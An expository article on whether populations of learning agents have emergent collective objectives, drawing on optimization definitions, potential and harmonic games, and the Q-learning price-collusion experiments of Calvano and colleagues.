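# Emergent collective objectives in populations of learning AI agents

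## What would it mean for a group of learning agents to have an objective?

A learning agent is a program that acts, observes what follows, and adjusts its behavior to increase a number chosen by its designer, called the reward. When several learning agents share an environment, each adapts to the others while they adapt to it, and the group can settle on an outcome that no designer wrote into any of the rewards. A collective objective is an outcome of this kind, or a function of outcomes, that the group reliably moves toward even though no member has it as a goal. Examples include high prices among pricing algorithms, conventions among coordinating agents, and crashes in markets of trading agents.

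The easiest case to picture is two firms that sell similar products online and each let a program set prices, rewarding it for that firm's own profit. The programs exchange no messages, and nobody has told either of them to keep prices up. After a long period of trial and error, both charge more than they normally would under competition. Calvano and colleagues (2020) produced this result in the best-known experiment on the subject, which *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (2024) summarizes. Their programs used Q-learning, which estimates the long-run reward of each action in each situation and updates those estimates from experience. Each program also learned to cut its price when the other did, then gradually raise it again.

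We might naturally say that the pair is "trying" to keep prices high. Whether that is literally true depends on what counts as an objective.

### Terms from games and learning

A small invented game can introduce the vocabulary. Sellers A and B each choose a high or low price, and each cell lists A's profit, then B's.

| | B prices high | B prices low |
|---|---|---|
| A prices high | 10, 10 | 3, 12 |
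| A prices low | 12, 3 | 6, 6 |

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only its own. Here, the equilibrium is for both sellers to price low, since a seller that raised its price alone would earn 3 instead of 6. Both pricing high is not an equilibrium, because either seller could earn 12 by undercutting the other. A supracompetitive price is one above the Nash equilibrium price of the game when the sellers play it once.

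In a repeated game, the same players meet repeatedly and can react to what happened in earlier rounds. A seller that undercuts its rival earns 12 instead of 10 today, but if the rival responds by keeping its own price low, both earn 6 from then on. High prices that a seller would undercut in a single round can therefore be an equilibrium of the repeated game.

An agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions based on what it observes, such as "charge today what the rival charged yesterday". Exploration means trying actions that currently look worse to learn their value. Without exploration, a seller that happened to do well with a low price early on might never learn what a high price earns.

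Finally, one can treat the whole group's learning as a single process. Its state is everything the agents have stored plus the prices they are charging, and each update changes that state slightly. An attractor is a state or cycle that the process settles into, and its basin of attraction is the set of starting states that lead to it.

### A definition without a mind in it

Alex Flint's essay *The ground of optimization* (2020) defines an optimizing system as one that tends to move toward a small set of target configurations from any point in a larger basin, and keeps moving toward the same set when disturbed on the way. This definition suits groups well because it does not require anyone to identify an agent first. One of the essay's examples is a program that finds the square root of two by repeatedly improving a guess. If someone overwrites the guess while the program is running, the next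 steps correct the error. Billiard balls in motion are not an optimizing system in this sense, because shifting one of them changes where they all come to rest.

Flint's definition deliberately covers the whole system, both what does the optimizing and what it acts on. In a room with a robot and a vase, it is easy to identify the robot as the engine and the vase as its object. A growing tree recovers from losing a branch and continues toward its full size, but no separate part of it directs the growth of the rest. Flint calls the degree to which a system can be divided into engine and object its duality. He also considers robustness (how many kinds of disturbance the system can absorb, and how large) and retargetability (whether a tiny change would give the system a different target while leaving it just as robust).

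A ball in a bowl easily passes this test. The target is the bottom, the basin is everything inside the rim, and a push only delays the ball's arrival. But the ball is robust to very few kinds of change. A barrier halfway down would stop it permanently, and a cube would not roll at all. Flint compares this with a ball and a robot whose task is to get the ball to the bottom. The robot can lift the ball over a barrier, which makes the system more robust, but a single wrong bit in the robot's memory may now keep the ball from reaching the bottom.

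In the market with two pricing programs, the target set is a narrow band of prices above the Nash price, and the basin is the set of initial estimates from which learning leads to that band. An experimenter can disturb the system by forcing one seller to cut its price for a round. In the experiment by Calvano and colleagues, prices recovered from cuts. The market is closer to the tree than to the robot with its vase, because each seller's policy makes sense only as a response to the other's, and it would be odd to pick one seller as the engine of high prices.

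Researchers have also found conditions under which high prices do not emerge or do not last. According to *Algorithmic collusion* (2021), a review of such experiments, the programs of Calvano and colleagues learned to compete when they could not see each other's past prices or when they gave too little weight to future profit. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025) describes studies in which high prices disappeared once the agents explored enough, and others in which high prices broke down when the learned policies moved from the training environment to a different market. Some of these conditions involve changing the programs themselves, not just disturbing the price.

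This comparison needs two qualifications. First, the experiments show what can happen among learning agents, but not how often it does, since there is little evidence that real firms commonly price with Q-learning, as *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* points out. Second, a ball released from a given spot always ends at the bottom, but two programs that start with identical estimates may end at different prices because they explore at random. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) shows mathematically that, in its model, supracompetitive prices emerge with a positive probability, for which it derives an explicit bound, and then last forever. For learning agents, it is therefore better to describe the basin by the share of training runs that reach the target from a given start.

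### Does everything that settles down qualify?

Readers of the essay soon objected that the definition is far too broad. For example, a metal bar with one hot end moves toward an even temperature from a vast range of starting points, and a black hole in the middle of a galaxy draws matter into itself. Flint accepted the black hole example, compared it with a ball rolling downhill, and conceded that the definition was not yet a good account of agency.

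In a comment published with *The ground of optimization*, one reviewer objected that the paper's definition leaves out learning. An agent, the reviewer argued, has to learn because it steers toward its outcome across many possible worlds without knowing in advance which one it is in. A definition that omits learning puts pandemics and global warming in the same class as dangerous AI, although they call for very different remedies. This criticism is fair, and pointing out that pricing programs learn only partly answers it, because the pair, taken as a whole, may not learn to reach its outcome in new circumstances even if each program learns.

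It is also unclear how "small" the target set must be, and whether a system is still optimizing if that set contains all possible states but one. One reader pointed out that someone could make the problem worse by adding any number of dummy variables to the description of a system and having the rules reset them to zero at every step. This makes the basin as large as one likes while the target stays the same size, so a dull system looks like an extremely powerful optimizer. The reader suggested always using the simplest description, but noted that the answer would still depend on what the observer finds simple.

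Another problem is that whether a system counts as optimizing depends on which outcome the observer has in mind. Flint says that a satellite is not an optimizing system, because it stays in its new orbit after a push. Another commenter answered that atmospheric drag reliably brings a satellite in low orbit to one outcome, wreckage on the ground.

Some participants proposed dropping the target set and asking whether the system keeps increasing some function of its state. Flint worried that every system would then qualify, because one can always invent a function that rises. A participant offered a rock in a box as a counterexample. Nothing happens in response when the rock is moved, so only a constant function fits, and a rule can exclude constants. Flint agreed and suggested measuring the degree of optimization by comparing the sizes of the target set and the basin. For the rock, the two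 are equal, so the degree is zero. This comparison works for extreme cases, but it needs a way of measuring size, which the discussion did not produce.

*Optimization Concepts in the Game of Life* (2021) tried to make the idea exact using Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die by fixed rules. A pattern *p* is robust for a property *P* within a set of surroundings *C* if placing *p* in any member of *C* eventually leads the grid to a state with property *P*. The basin of attraction is the largest such *C*. The essay discusses several measures of size, including the number of states, the number of live cells and the length of the shortest description, but doesn't settle on one. A correction to the essay withdrew its original claim that the empty board is an optimizing system, because every finite pattern would qualify on the same grounds.

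So the objection holds against a general theory of agency. It is less damaging to the study of particular groups, as long as the researcher fixes the target before running the experiment and has an independent reason to care about it. Prices are a good example because the Nash price and the monopoly price (the one that maximizes the sellers' total profit) can be calculated from demand and costs alone. Suppose two sellers each choose from 15 prices, giving 225 possible pairs. It would be worth explaining why nearly all training runs end in the same five pairs, but we would learn little from finding that they end somewhere among 200 pairs.

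### Three senses of "collective objective"

People who say a group has an objective may be making any of three claims, and evidence for one may provide little support for the others.

- **Attractor.** The group returns to a certain outcome, or to a cycle or narrow range of outcomes, after disturbances. This is Flint's sense.
- **Jointly increased function.** There is a function of the agents' choices that rises as they learn, so that the group behaves as if it were maximizing that function. The clearest cases are games with a potential function, a single function whose change equals each player's own change in payoff whenever that player alone switches action.
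- **Predictive goal.** Treating the group as one agent with a certain goal correctly predicts how it will respond when somebody changes its situation. Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026), in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, turn this idea into a formal definition.

An attractor is the easiest of these to establish, since it takes only repeated runs and a few disturbances. The stronger claims neither follow from an attractor nor imply one, and there are worked-out examples of both cases.

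Take the jointly increased function first. Leonardos, Piliouras and Spendlove (2021), in *Exploration-Exploitation in Multi-Agent Competition*, studied networks of agents in which every link is a two-player contest. Each agent *k* has a payoff *u_k* and a positive weight *w_k*, and the weighted payoffs add up to zero whatever the agents do:

Σ *w_k* *u_k* = 0.

All the agents use a smooth form of Q-learning with an exploration rate *T_k* above zero, where a higher rate means more random choices. The paper proves that the exploring agents have exactly one equilibrium, and that it is an attractor: learning converges to it exponentially fast from any start in which every action has some chance of being chosen.

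Yet what could the group be maximizing? The weighted total of the payoffs cannot be the answer, for it is zero at the beginning, zero at the end and zero all the way between. One quantity does change steadily. If *D* measures how far the current mix of choices *x* lies from the equilibrium mix *p*, with each agent's share weighted by *w_k*, then

d*D*/d*t* = −Σ *w_k* *T_k* [*D*(*p_k* ‖ *x_k*) + *D*(*x_k* ‖ *p_k*)],

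where *D*(*p_k* ‖ *x_k*) is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. The right-hand side is negative until the agents arrive, so the distance always shrinks. One could flip the sign and announce that the group maximizes closeness to its equilibrium. But this only repeats that the group goes where it goes. For the claim to have content, somebody must be able to write the function down from the agents' choices and payoffs without already knowing where learning will end.

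Even an attractor is not guaranteed. Leonardos and colleagues found that the agents may circle forever if some of them do not explore. Hussain and Belardinelli (2023), in *Beyond Strict Competition*, note that learning often fails to converge when a game is not zero-sum, and show that in games close to zero-sum the agents reach a neighborhood of a single equilibrium. The size of that neighborhood depends on the exploration rates and on how far the game is from zero-sum. A group's target may therefore be a region or a loop rather than a point. Flint's essay allows for loops, but its example of a satellite in orbit is a poor one because, by Flint's own account, the satellite does not return to its orbit after a push.

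An attractor differs even more from a predictive goal. Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, define an agent as a system that would choose a different policy if its actions had different effects. A rock may be the right size to block a pipe, but it would not change if the pipe were wider, so reducing the flow of water is not its goal. In their main example, a mouse on ice starts in the middle of three squares. It chooses left or right and slips the other way a quarter of the time. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. Going right finds the cheese 70 percent of the time (0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1), and going left 30 percent. If an experimenter makes the cheese 90 percent likely to be on the left instead, these percentages swap, and a mouse that has had a chance to learn this goes left. This response justifies saying that the mouse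 is after the cheese.

By the same reasoning, a policy that has stopped learning counts as an agent only together with the process that trained it. Kenton and colleagues point out that a thermostat would behave the same way if somebody rewired the heater to cool the room. Its designers would have built it differently had they known, so the thermostat, too, counts as an agent only together with the process that created it.

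An experimenter could switch off learning in two trained seller programs that both charge a high price, then force one to cut its price. If both returned to the high price within a few rounds, that would be good evidence that the high price is an attractor. The experimenter could then change customer demand so that a moderate price would earn both sellers more. A pair with the goal of maximizing joint profit should lower its prices, but the frozen programs would follow their old rules and return to the old price. If learning were left on, the pair might find the new price, but the goal would then belong to the sellers together with their learning process.

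Predictions based on an ascribed goal also count only if they could turn out to be false. Jørgensen and colleagues observe that every system behaves rationally with respect to a constant utility, one that gives all outcomes the same value. Ascribing this utility to a system never produces a false prediction, because it produces no substantive prediction. They therefore treat a case as non-trivial only if the system behaves differently in at least two situations. As in the discussion of the rock in its box, the constant function has to be excluded for the word "goal" to be informative.

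### A working test

For most of the experiments on groups of learning agents, the practical question is whether there is a collective outcome to explain at all. Three conditions settle this:

1. The outcome is in no member's reward.
2. The group reaches it from many different starting points.
3. The group restores it after a disturbance.

Passing this test shows only that the group has an attractor that no one asked for. Checking the first condition means reading the reward functions. Each pricing program's reward includes its own firm's profit, but not the rival's profit or the general level of prices. An outcome that passes the test may be good or bad for the members. Both sellers gain from high prices, while nearly everybody may lose in a crash. Passing also doesn't show whether the outcome is good for society. A competitive price can pass as well as an inflated one, though high prices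 attract more attention because customers pay them.

Testing the other two conditions requires experiments with many training runs, using different initial estimates and random choices, followed by interventions such as a forced price cut. The choice of intervention matters because a group might recover from a price cut but not from the replacement of a member. Andrew Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* discusses outcomes that survive replacement, where it makes little difference which agent carries out which step. The essay's example is a group of people walking to a restaurant. A person who wanders off soon rejoins, and the person in front may change along the way. The walk meets the third condition but fails the first, because the walkers all intend to go to the restaurant.

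Critch's main example fits better. It is a set of fictional scenarios in which competitive pressure leads companies to automate. The scenarios vary in whether managers or engineers are automated first and in how readily banks adapt, but all lead to an economy that humans no longer control. They are not evidence, but they illustrate how an outcome could depend more on the structure of a situation than on any participant. Critch also advised against treating such processes as agents, arguing that this would create more confusion than it was worth.

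Explicit agreements fail the first condition, in spirit if not always in the letter. In the American case against Topkins, which *Learning to Charge More* recounts, sellers of posters on Amazon's marketplace agreed on prices and then wrote code telling their pricing software to carry out the agreement, so the software only did what its owners had decided. Liability under US law depends on an agreement of this sort, and high prices that arise without any communication are generally legal. Economists blur this distinction by using the word "collusion" in more than one way. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) separates supracompetitive pricing, which describes only the prices, from collusion in the narrow sense, where the behavior of several firms jointly sustains those prices. But it uses "algorithmic collusion" in the broad sense, as much of the literature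 does.

A team's objective is not emergent if a designer supplied it and every member receives it as reward. *Emergence of Hierarchies in Multi-Agent Self-Organizing Systems Pursuing a Joint Objective* (2025) examines whether teams of agents trained this way on one shared task develop hierarchies without instructions to do so. Such a hierarchy would be emergent, even though the objective is not. In *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026), the agents have no common task, and each seeks only empowerment, roughly the degree of influence that its actions have over its own future. Distinct group behaviors still appear, including in a large simulated flock. This meets the first condition, but the other two need separate evidence, especially since the kind of group behavior depended sensitively on the agents' relative abilities and on how their actions affected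 one another.

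## When do self-interested learners jointly maximize a function none of them has?

Game theory gives the idea of a jointly increased function an exact form. In an exact potential game, a single function φ records every player's incentives. Write *u_i* for the payoff of player *i*, and take any two situations *a* and *a′* that differ only in what player *i* does. Then

*u_i*(*a′*) − *u_i*(*a*) = φ(*a′*) − φ(*a*).

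In *Simultaneous Best-Response Dynamics in Random Potential Games*, Ashkenazi-Golan, Mergoni Cecchelli and Plumb (2025) trace the idea of potential games to work by Rosenthal in 1973, which Monderer and Shapley developed in 1996.

The game of high and low prices from the previous section has a potential, φ. If φ is 0 when both sellers price high, it must be 2 when one prices low, because a seller that undercuts gains 2 (from 10 to 12). It must be 5 when both price low, because the other seller gains 3 (from 3 to 6) by following. As each seller cuts its price to raise its own profit, φ rises from 0 to 2 to 5, while joint profit falls from 20 to 15 to 12. The two sellers therefore jointly maximize φ at the prices where their joint profit is lowest.

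In a finite game, if players move one at a time and each switches actions only when it gains, the switching must end. Every switch raises φ, so the group can never return to an earlier combination of actions, and there are only finitely many combinations. The switching stops only when no player can gain by switching alone, which is a Nash equilibrium. The players need not know φ, one another's payoffs, or even their own best action, since any improvement is enough.

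The payoffs also determine φ, up to an added constant, because changing one player's action at a time leads from any situation to any other. Someone who has only the payoff table can therefore write φ down before the agents have learned anything, which answers Flint's worry that an observer can always invent a function that rises.

### Two firms that choose quantities

Suppose two firms sell the same product and each chooses how much to produce. The more they sell in total, the lower the price, and firm *i* earns *q_i*(12 − *q_1* − *q_2*) after costs. The potential is

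φ = 12(*q_1* + *q_2*) − *q_1*² − *q_2*² − *q_1* *q_2*.

If firm 1 raises its output slightly, its profit and φ both change at the rate 12 − 2*q_1* − *q_2*. The same holds for firm 2 with the subscripts swapped. The two rates are both zero only at *q_1* = *q_2* = 4, where φ has its single peak, 48.

Joint profit and welfare would be more natural candidates for the pair's objective. Joint profit is *Q*(12 − *Q*), where *Q* is total output, and peaks at *Q* = 6. Welfare, the buyers' benefit minus the cost of production, is 12*Q* − *Q*²/2 and peaks at *Q* = 12.

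| Outputs | Potential φ | Joint profit | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 3) | 45 | 36 | 54 |
| (4, 4) | 48 | 32 | 64 |
| (6, 6) | 36 | 0 | 72 |

If the firms start at (3, 3), firm 1's best output is 4.5. Its profit rises from 18 to 20.25, and φ rises by the same 2.25, but joint profit drops to 33.75. Firm 2's best reply is then 3.75, which raises both its profit and φ by 0.56. Each reply halves the remaining distance to 4, so the outputs converge to (4, 4). There the firms earn less than they could have together, and still produce less than the efficient amount.

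φ equals joint profit plus *q_1* *q_2*. When firm 1 sells one more unit, the price falls by 1 and firm 2 loses *q_2*. Joint profit includes that loss but firm 1's own profit does not, and adding *q_1* *q_2* cancels it. φ also equals firm 1's actual profit plus the profit firm 2 would earn if it had the market to itself. There is no accounting reason to calculate φ, but it can be used to predict what the firms do. If a tax lowered the 12 to 9, the peak of φ would move to (3, 3), and firms that kept adjusting would move there too.

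### What changes when everyone moves at once

The argument for convergence assumed that the players take turns, but learning programs often don't. Suppose two agents want to meet at one of two places, and each goes where the other was last time. If they start apart, they swap places forever. The game has a potential, but the potential never rises, because each agent's move would be an improvement only if the other stayed put.

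In large two-player games, players who switch to their best replies simultaneously often cycle instead of reaching an equilibrium. Ashkenazi-Golan and colleagues studied simultaneous best replies in games where the values of the potential are drawn at random. They proved that two players with enough actions fall into a two-step cycle within log ε / log(3/4) rounds with probability at least 1 − ε. For ε = 0.01, that is about 16 rounds. The players then alternate between (*a*, *b*) and (*a′*, *b′*), although (*a*, *b′*) and (*a′*, *b*) are both Nash equilibria. In simulations with three or more players, the probability of reaching an equilibrium approached one as the number of actions grew.

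Random payoffs may make larger groups look more stable than they are, though. If a third firm joins the quantity game and all three start at zero output, each firm's best reply is 6. Each then faces a combined output of 12 from its rivals, so its best reply is zero, and all three alternate between 0 and 6 indefinitely.

Sufficiently small steps avoid this trouble. If every agent in a potential game makes small changes in whatever direction raises its own payoff, the group climbs φ, though it may not stop at every equilibrium on the way. Mazumdar, Ratliff and Sastry (2018) show in *On Gradient-Based Learning in Continuous Games* that such learners almost surely avoid some local Nash equilibria, even in potential games. Take φ = 3*xy* − *x*² − *y*², where one agent controls *x* and the other *y*. At (0, 0) neither can gain alone, since φ falls if only one of them moves. But φ rises if both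 move equally in the same direction, from 0 at (0, 0) to 1 at (1, 1). Almost any small disturbance therefore grows until the agents have left the equilibrium, so φ is a better guide to their path here than the list of equilibria.

### Games with nothing to climb

In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails. The first wins 1 from the second if the coins match and loses 1 if they differ. If both coins show heads, the second player gains 2 by switching to tails. The first player then gains 2 by switching as well, and after two more switches that each gain 2 for the player who switches, both coins show heads again. A potential would have to rise by 2 at each of the four steps and still return to its starting value, which is impossible, so the game has no potential.

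Candogan, Menache and colleagues (2010), in *Flows and Decompositions of Games*, turn this observation into a theory of all finite games. They draw a game as a network whose points are the possible situations. A line connects two points if only one player's action differs between them, and each line carries the gain or loss of the player who switches. A potential exists if one can assign a height to every point so that each gain is a difference in height. They prove that every finite game splits uniquely into three parts:

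- a potential part, whose gains come from differences in height;
- a harmonic part, whose gains run around in loops;
- a nonstrategic part, made of payoffs that a player receives because of what others do and cannot affect by its own choice.

If two players have the same number of actions, the potential part comes from the average of their payoffs and the harmonic part from half the difference between them, with a correction to each part that removes nonstrategic payoffs. The split therefore separates the players' common interest from their conflict.

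A harmonic game has no potential part. For any combination of actions, consider every switch that one player could make while the others keep their actions. The resulting changes in the switching players' payoffs add up to zero. In matching pennies, one player would gain 2 by switching and the other would lose 2. At an equilibrium without randomizing, no switch brings a gain, so the total can be zero only if every switch leaves the switching player's payoff unchanged. That would take a coincidence in the payoffs, so harmonic games almost never have such an equilibrium. Choosing all actions with equal probability is always an equilibrium, but learners need not settle there.

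*No-regret learning in harmonic games* (2024) examines agents that favor the actions with the best record so far while keeping some weight on the others. These agents have no regret, meaning that in the long run each does about as well as it would have done with the best single action in hindsight. The paper proves that in an idealized, continuous-time version, their behavior is Poincaré recurrent in every harmonic game, which means that from almost every starting point they keep returning arbitrarily close to where they began.

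Recurrence rules out an exact potential and, more generally, any continuous function of the agents' strategies that keeps rising as they learn. Such a function would eventually exceed its starting value by some fixed amount and never fall back. But the agents return arbitrarily close to their starting strategies, where the function must be close to its starting value. So these learners don't jointly maximize any such function, even though each is improving its own payoff.

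Zero-sum games can have potentials too, so the payoffs in matching pennies adding up to zero doesn't explain this. If each of two players can press a button that moves one coin from the other player to itself, their payoffs always cancel, but φ is the number of players who press, and both will. Learners can also settle in a harmonic game. The theorem of Leonardos and colleagues on exploring agents covers matching pennies, so agents with a steady rate of exploration settle at even odds, which is an attractor even though there is no potential.

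### How well does the potential part predict convergence?

Most games mix common interest and conflict, so it would be useful to know how much of each is compatible with convergence. Bichler, Mertikopoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing the Convergence of Game Dynamics via Potentialness*, define the potentialness of a game as

*P* = ‖potential part‖ / (‖potential part‖ + ‖harmonic part‖),

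where the bars stand for the overall size of the gains and losses in each part. It is 1 for a potential game and 0 for a harmonic one. The prisoner's dilemma scores 1.00, matching pennies 0.00, and one version of the battle of the sexes (a couple who want to go out together but prefer different events) 0.94. The Shapley game, a three-action game in which learners are known to cycle, scores 0.36.

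Bichler and colleagues then generated a million random games for each combination of players and actions, drawing every payoff independently between 0 and 1. As they added players or actions, potentialness fell on average and varied less between games. To test convergence, they had agents use a standard learning rule that multiplies the probability of each action by a factor that grows exponentially with that action's payoff, then rescales the probabilities. They counted a run as converged if, within 2,000 steps, no agent could improve its payoff by more than about one part in a hundred million.

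Learning rarely converged in games with a potentialness below 0.4 and mostly converged in games above 0.6. One reason is that such learning can converge only to a strict equilibrium, where any player who switches alone does worse, and games with high potentialness are more likely to have one. But the relationship also held among games with at least one strict equilibrium, and it held when Bichler and colleagues started learning from 25 random points in each game instead of from equal probabilities.

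Potentialness is a weaker predictor for a particular game, because games with similar potentialness varied widely in the share of starting points that led to equilibrium. A regulator studying a single market would learn something from its potentialness but would still have to run simulations.

Auctions are a more realistic test. In an all-pay auction, every bidder pays its bid, but only the highest bidder gets the prize. Bidders who know what the prize is worth to each other have reason to keep outbidding one another until the bids are too high to be worthwhile, then drop out and start again. This auction had the lowest potentialness of the economic games studied, and the learners did not converge. They did converge in first-price and second-price auctions and in contests where the chance of winning is proportional to the bid, all of which had higher potentialness. When bidders in the all-pay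 auction knew only their own valuation, potentialness rose and learning reached an equilibrium. That comparison covered only two bidders with four possible bids, because the calculation grows exponentially with the number of agents, which makes it infeasible for a population of hundreds.

### Agents that also change their connections

Learners who climb a potential may stop on a low peak. The quantity game has only one peak, but a game with many agents can have an enormous number, and selfish improvement ends at whichever is nearby. Watson, Mills and Buckley (2011) found in *Global adaptation in networks of selfish components* that a group can get much better at finding high peaks if its members can also adjust how strongly they are tied to one another.

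Each agent in their model chooses a behavior *s_i*, either +1 or −1, and receives

*u_i* = Σ_j ω_ij *s_i* *s_j*.

A positive connection ω_ij rewards agent *i* for matching agent *j*, and a negative one rewards it for differing. The connections are symmetric at the start (ω_ij = ω_ji), which makes this a potential game. If an agent gains by switching, its neighbors' utilities rise by the same total amount, so φ is half the sum of all utilities. Unlike the potential in the quantity game, φ measures how well the group is doing. An individual neighbor may still lose, and some conflicts have no solution. If *i* and *j* are rewarded for matching, *j* and *k* for matching, and *i* and *k* for differing, at least one of the three pairs will miss its reward.

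Now let each agent slowly change its connections as well, again only for its own immediate benefit. Since the connection to *j* contributes ω_ij *s_i* *s_j*, the agent gains by raising ω_ij when the two behaviors match and lowering it when they differ. With a small step size *r*, the change is

Δω_ij = *r* *s_i* *s_j*.

This is Hebb's rule from neuroscience, by which a connection grows stronger when both its ends are active together. In an artificial neural network, the rule creates an associative memory, a system that can restore a stored pattern from a damaged copy. The selfish agents end up applying the same rule, although no one designed them to form a memory.

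On its own, this would only lock in the first equilibrium the group found. So at regular intervals, Watson and colleagues scrambled all the behaviors but kept the connections, then let the agents settle again. Because the connections changed slowly, they came to reflect many equilibria and not just the latest one. Frequently visited equilibria gained larger basins of attraction and so were visited even more. In systems made up of many pairwise ties, better equilibria tend to have larger basins from the start, which gives them an advantage.

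One simulation had 100 agents in 20 modules of five, with connections of strength 1 within modules and 0.01 between them. When a module is unanimous, each agent in it receives an influence of 4 from the other members and at most 0.95 from outside, so it never switches alone. Every combination of unanimous modules is therefore an equilibrium, which makes 2²⁰ equilibria, or a little over a million. Only the two in which all 100 agents agree have the highest total utility.

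With fixed connections, 0.08 percent of the settling periods ended at one of these two. After 150 periods of slow adjustment, 95.8 percent did. The researchers measured total utility with the original connections, so the agents could not score better by redefining what they wanted. In a second network of 120 agents with random positive and negative ties, 99.56 percent of the equilibria found beforehand were worse than the one the group reached most often afterwards.

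In the modular network, the adjustable connections could favor the best outcome, full agreement, before the group had ever reached it. With these connections, the group first reached full agreement after about 76 settling periods on average, compared with about 1,010 when the connections were fixed. This is probably because the weak ties between modules make any two modules agree slightly more often than they disagree. The adjustable connections accumulate this small bias pair by pair, and the combined effect favors agreement across the whole group.

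The result depends on four conditions. The agents must change both their behaviors and their connections selfishly, the connections must change much more slowly than the behaviors, the group must already have several equilibria, and something must keep disturbing it so that it visits many of them. A game with a single equilibrium, such as one prisoner's dilemma, leaves nothing to select. Without symmetric connections, the best outcome may not be an equilibrium, so reinforcement cannot enlarge its basin. Watson and colleagues conjecture, but do not prove, that the average outcome would still improve. Their agents are also much simpler than Q-learning programs, and factors other than total utility can also decide which of several conventions a population adopts.

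### What a potential leaves out

Exact potentials are rare. A game between two players with two actions each has eight payoffs, and Candogan and colleagues assign three dimensions to the potential part, one to the harmonic part and four to the nonstrategic part. The game has an exact potential only if the harmonic part is zero, which means that the gains around the loop cancel exactly. With ten players, the harmonic part has 4,097 dimensions and the potential part 1,023. A game with randomly drawn payoffs has an exact potential with probability zero, and the growing share of harmonic dimensions is consistent with the decline in potentialness that Bichler and colleagues observed.

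Real markets and networks are not random games. Congestion games, for example, in which the cost of using a road or server depends on how many others use it, always have a potential. If every payoff in a game is within ε of its counterpart in a potential game, then any equilibrium of the potential game is also approximately an equilibrium of the original, where no player could gain more than 2ε by switching strategies.

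A potential is also defined for a particular set of actions. The potential of the one-round pricing game peaks at low prices, yet the programs of Calvano and colleagues learned to charge high ones. The payoff table for a single round gives payoffs only for prices, but each program was learning a rule for responding to its rival.

Finally, a potential need not measure anything that anyone values. It depends only on what players gain by switching, so the nonstrategic part of a game, which players cannot change through their own choices, does not affect it. Suppose each seller in the pricing game received an extra 10 whenever its rival priced low. Neither seller can affect its own bonus, so φ still rises from 0 to 2 to 5 and both still end with low prices. But each now earns 16 at low prices, compared with 10 if both price high, so the outcome that was worst for the pair is now best for both.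 A designer who controls the rewards may be able to create a potential worth maximizing, but two competing firms have no such designer.

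## How do independent Q-learning algorithms arrive at high prices?

High prices can come from learned responses to a rival or from wrong estimates, formed through trial and error, of what a price would earn. How the program updates its estimates determines which of these happens.

### The learning rule

A Q-learning program keeps a table with one entry, *Q*(*s*, *a*), for each situation *s* and each action *a*. The entry estimates the total profit from taking action *a* now and the best-looking actions afterwards, with later profit counting for less. Suppose the program charges price *a* in situation *s*, earns a profit π, and then faces situation *s′*. It updates the entry as follows:

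new *Q*(*s*, *a*) = (1 − α) *Q*(*s*, *a*) + α [π + δ max *Q*(*s′*, *a′*)],

where the maximum is over all prices *a′* available in the new situation. The learning rate α sets how far the entry moves toward the new evidence, and the discount factor δ sets how much the future counts. If the entry is 5, the profit is 0.3 and the best entry in the new situation is 6, then with α = 0.15 and δ = 0.95 the bracket comes to 6 and the entry rises to 5.15. Every other entry in the table stays as it was.

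Q-learning finds the best policy for a single learner in an environment with fixed rules, as long as the program keeps trying every action in every situation and gradually experiments less. Two learners have no such guarantee, because each keeps changing the other's environment. Researchers therefore have to run the programs and see where they settle.

### A market with two sellers and fifteen prices

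The market in the experiment by Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, has two similar products, and buyers may also buy neither. Demand follows the logit formula, a standard model of how buyers choose among alternatives. Seller 1 sells

*q_1* = e^((2 − *p_1*)/0.25) / [e^((2 − *p_1*)/0.25) + e^((2 − *p_2*)/0.25) + 1],

where *p_1* and *p_2* are the two prices. Each unit costs 1 to produce, so the seller's profit is (*p_1* − 1)*q_1*. The Nash price of a single round is about 1.473 and the monopoly price about 1.925.

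The collusion index gives the position of a price between these two:

collusion index = (price − Nash price) / (monopoly price − Nash price).

For a price of 1.775, it is 0.302/0.452, or about 0.67. Calvano and colleagues report a similar measure for profit, the profit gain, which is 0 at the Nash profit and 1 at the monopoly profit. The two measures can differ considerably:

| Both sellers charge | Each sells | Each earns | Collusion index | Profit gain |
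|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.473 (Nash) | 0.471 | 0.223 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.775 | 0.416 | 0.322 | 0.67 | 0.87 |
| 1.925 (monopoly) | 0.365 | 0.337 | 1 | 1 |

Profit changes little near the monopoly price, so two-thirds of the price increase brings almost nine-tenths of the extra profit. At 1.775, each seller still has a clear incentive to undercut the other. A seller that lowered its price to about 1.60 would raise its profit in that round by some 10 percent, to about 0.353, and reduce its rival's to about 0.23.

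The programs chose from 15 evenly spaced prices, ranging from just below the Nash price to just above the monopoly price. Each program remembered only the last pair of prices, which gives 15 × 15 = 225 situations and 3,375 entries per table. In the main experiment, the learning rate was 0.15 and the discount factor 0.95. The entries started at the values that would be correct if the rival priced at random forever.

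The programs explored using an ε-greedy rule, in which a program picks a price at random with probability ε and otherwise picks the price with the highest entry. ε began at 1 and shrank as e^(−β*t*), where *t* is the number of periods so far and β = 0.000004, so it halved about every 173,000 periods. A run ended once neither program had changed its preferred price in any situation for 100,000 periods in a row.

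### What the programs charged

Nearly all runs settled, with prices almost always above the Nash price but rarely as high as the monopoly price. Calvano and colleagues tried 10,000 combinations of learning rate and exploration schedule, and the average profit gain ranged from 70 to 90 percent. It was 85 percent across the 1,000 runs of the main experiment. Two sellers charging the same price would earn that much at a price of about 1.77, which corresponds to a collusion index of about 0.65.

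The two programs settled on the same constant price in only 28 percent of the runs. In another 37 percent, each program's price was constant but the two prices differed. Prices alternated between two pairs in 24 percent of the runs and followed a longer cycle in the remaining 12 percent. The profit gain was slightly lower in the longer cycles, at 79 percent.

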